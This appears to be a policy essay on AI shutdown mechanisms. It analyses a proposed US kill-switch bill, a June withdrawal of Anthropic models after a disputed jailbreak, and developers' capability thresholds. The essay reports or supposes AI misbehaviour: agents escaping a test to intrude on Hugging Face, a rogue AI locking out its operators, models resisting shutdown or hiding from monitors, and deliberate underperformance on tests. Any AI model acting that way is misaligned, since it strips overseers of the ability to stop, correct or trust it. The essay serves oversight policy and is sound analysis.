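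An official ordering a shutdown also has to know who should receive the order. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) compares these proposals to the safety instrumented systems in refineries and lists what an official would need to know before issuing an order: where the incident is coming from, what the least disruptive way to stop it is, who controls that mechanism, and how to check that it worked. Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. An official who wanted to order a shutdown on 16 July would not have known whom to send the order to.

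Cutting the electricity wouldn't solve this problem. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that US officials couldn't lawfully cut the power fast enough and might have difficulty finding the hardware. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. The conditions for deciding to stop a system have received less attention than who decides or how the decision is carried out.

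A company that thought the Secretary's order was wrong could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours. The Secretary would then have five days to respond, and no response would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Disobeying the order would cost up to $20 million a day, about 15 times the daily revenue of the smallest company the bill covers. The company would have to obey the order while it asks for reconsideration, which is sensible in an emergency. However, these rules don't specify how strong the evidence must be, and the bill has no procedure for deciding when a stopped system is safe to restart.

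Bad triggers would also be hard to correct. The department would have to update its definitions of the covered companies and systems every year, but changing the list of covered incidents would take another act of Congress. Engineers, by contrast, revise setpoints when experience shows that a trip fires too late or too often.

### Arguments over the bill

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. At the end of November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair that month, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends.

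The supporters' main argument is that no US law requires the companies with the most powerful models to be able to turn them off. Taken alone, this argument is hard to dispute. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites a poll in which 86% of voters favoured such a requirement. It also quotes Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network, who argues that companies able to monitor and stop their agents will win customers and work in higher-stakes markets. If he is right, companies would have a commercial reason to provide the monitoring that the bill leaves out.

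The same announcement says the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents", meaning the Hugging Face intrusion in July and the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June. The bill's text doesn't support this very well. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the intrusion began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI hadn't released, and the bill covers neither tests nor unreleased models. The exclusion for tests covers red-teaming, which the bill defines as taking place in a "controlled environment", and "other structured testing", which it doesn't define. A lawyer might argue that agents on the open internet had left the controlled environment, but the test might still count as other structured testing, and the model would still be an unreleased research model that OpenAI hadn't sold.

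Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off, and when it would be justified. The bill does give the decision to the Secretary, who would first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, then act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which CyberScoop identifies as the agency that would hold the power. The bill also lists what an order could shut off, from one user's access to the whole system, but doesn't explain how to choose. The objection about justification is more serious, because a dispute over whether an agent's goal was "intended" could last much longer than the emergency.

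Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen make a different argument against the idea in the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). They begin with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. They regard such scenarios as good science fiction but a bad basis for policy. The scenario still exposes a weakness in the bill, which asks for a "technical capability" without requiring that it be out of the AI's reach. This is a reason to put the switch on separate equipment, which the department could require in its rules. A harder problem is that a switch able to stop a model for everyone would attract anyone who wanted to disable a country's AI defences before attacking it.

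Feldgoise and colleagues also link to a September executive order from California's governor, a Senate bill and another House bill on the same subject. Britain's government rejected calls for a kill switch the same month, as Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. Lieu is also drafting a bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure, which could matter more for triggers because officials can't act on an incident that nobody has measured.

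### A stop that nobody could agree on

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to identify its users' nationalities, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

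The shutdown itself worked. Perez cites a report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, and the models went off. The dispute was about the trigger, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both accounts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that a tester had found a narrow jailbreak, which turned up a few minor software flaws. It said the government already knew of these flaws and other public models could find them too.

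Both sides accepted that somebody had got past a safeguard. This was an early sign, since nobody had shown any harm, but it was a risk indicator rather than a precursor, because it showed that misuse had become easier, not that anyone had begun it. A risk indicator can still justify a shutdown. Staff at Buncefield, for example, would have been right to take Tank 912 out of service if they learned that its overflow switch was broken. But an overflow switch usually either works or doesn't, whereas determined testers find a way past almost every AI safeguard, so no model would stay online for long if any jailbreak were enough to shut it down.

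A usable trigger would therefore have to measure how much the jailbreak added. Testers could have put the same requests to other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and compared the results. Withdrawing Fable would have protected very little if those models found the same flaws, but the government would have had a strong case if only Fable produced a working weapon. Nothing in the order suggests that anyone had chosen such a test in advance, and the government has not published its legal basis. Rozenshtein also notes reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. People accept a pressure trip partly because it fires at 15 bar whoever owns the vessel.

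Export law also had little to do with the hazard, because it restricts people by nationality and a jailbreak works for anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the legal authority was plausible but doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export, and describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

The restart was better designed than the stop. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the demonstrated jailbreak, and access returned in stages, ending with worldwide release on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal. Anyone could check whether the restart condition was met by trying the jailbreak again. However, the condition didn't specify what would happen when somebody found another jailbreak.

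Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch*, argues that the episode proves the government needs his bill, because officials had no defined thresholds and no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. The criticism is fair, and the bill would at least have required Anthropic to be able to suspend particular users or patterns of use. But it would not have given the Secretary emergency power to act in June, because a tester's jailbreak isn't a covered incident and the models hadn't resisted shutdown, hidden anything from a monitor or killed anybody. Those who think the withdrawal was an overreaction may see this as an advantage of the bill.

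### Thresholds that companies set themselves

The leading developers' safety frameworks use much earlier triggers. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets them at "High" and "Critical" capability in areas such as biology and hacking. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" for similar dangers.

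Google DeepMind's framework also sets an alert threshold below each of these levels, to warn that a model might reach that level before the next round of tests. Industrial setpoints are placed below safety limits for the same reason. Suppose the dangerous level is a score of 80, models gain up to 5 points between tests, and a test can score a model up to 3 points too low. The alert should then come at 72 or lower. This calculation fails if progress speeds up or if a model deliberately does badly on the test.

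These thresholds can prevent a company from releasing a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, which a kill switch can't do. But they measure what a model could do, which stays the same from one minute to the next. A model that scores 75 is equally capable when it sorts old files and when it deletes the backups. A capability threshold is therefore a risk indicator, like the Amoco finding about startups, and a monitor can't use it to decide when to stop a particular run.

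Perez compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that none provides for halting a model that is already running. In practice, the companies have gone further than these documents. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing agents, also described in Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), is a trigger for a running system. But the rule is an internal procedure, so the company can relax it when the alerts become inconvenient.

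### Forty instruments and 1,213 incidents

Perez surveyed forty laws, policies and other instruments for governing AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Seven contain binding requirements about stopping AI systems. Korea's law on "intelligent information services" is one of the few that provide for an emergency shutdown, but only when a government agency requests it. None of the forty fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve and when the system may run again. The AI Kill Switch Act would handle evidence better than most, because it would require a company under an order to keep the model's weights and operating records.

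Perez found that about 80% of 1,213 incidents involved no stop. The incidents came from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm. Two language models from rival companies separately classified the roughly 1,400 original reports, following a protocol Perez had fixed in advance.

When a stop was possible but nobody made one, what was missing depended on the type of harm. For deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, it was mostly clear legal authority, because somebody had a practical way to intervene. For vehicles, robots and agents, the gap was mostly technical. Stops also became more common as systems became more autonomous, which Perez treats as an early indication about agents. This may be because a robot that has hit someone is usually still running where people can see it, while a deepfake video has often done its damage before anyone thinks of stopping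 the program that made it.

Fixing the protocol first kept Perez from adjusting the categories to suit the results, and using two companies' models guarded against the quirks of either. But the two classifications aren't independent. Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who investigated the incident separately. Both models also read the same report. A news story about a fraud may not mention whether the bank could have frozen the account, and any classification that depends on that detail is then a guess. The finding that no stop happened is therefore more trustworthy than the finding about why.

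The 80% isn't the failure rate of AI shutdowns either, because a database of harms will miss many cases where somebody stopped a system before it hurt anyone, just as a list of burst vessels would leave out every successful pressure trip. To estimate a probability of failure on demand, Perez would need to know how often people or software stopped a system in time, and hardly anyone publishes that number.

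Perez concludes that existing institutions can stop an AI system once the harm is visible, but are much weaker at interrupting small harms before they add up or catastrophic harms that happen too fast. The Kill Switch Act's $100 million damage threshold has both weaknesses. A fraud that takes $400 from each of 200,000 people totals $80 million, which is below the threshold. An attack on a power grid might pass the threshold within hours, long before anyone had added up the losses.
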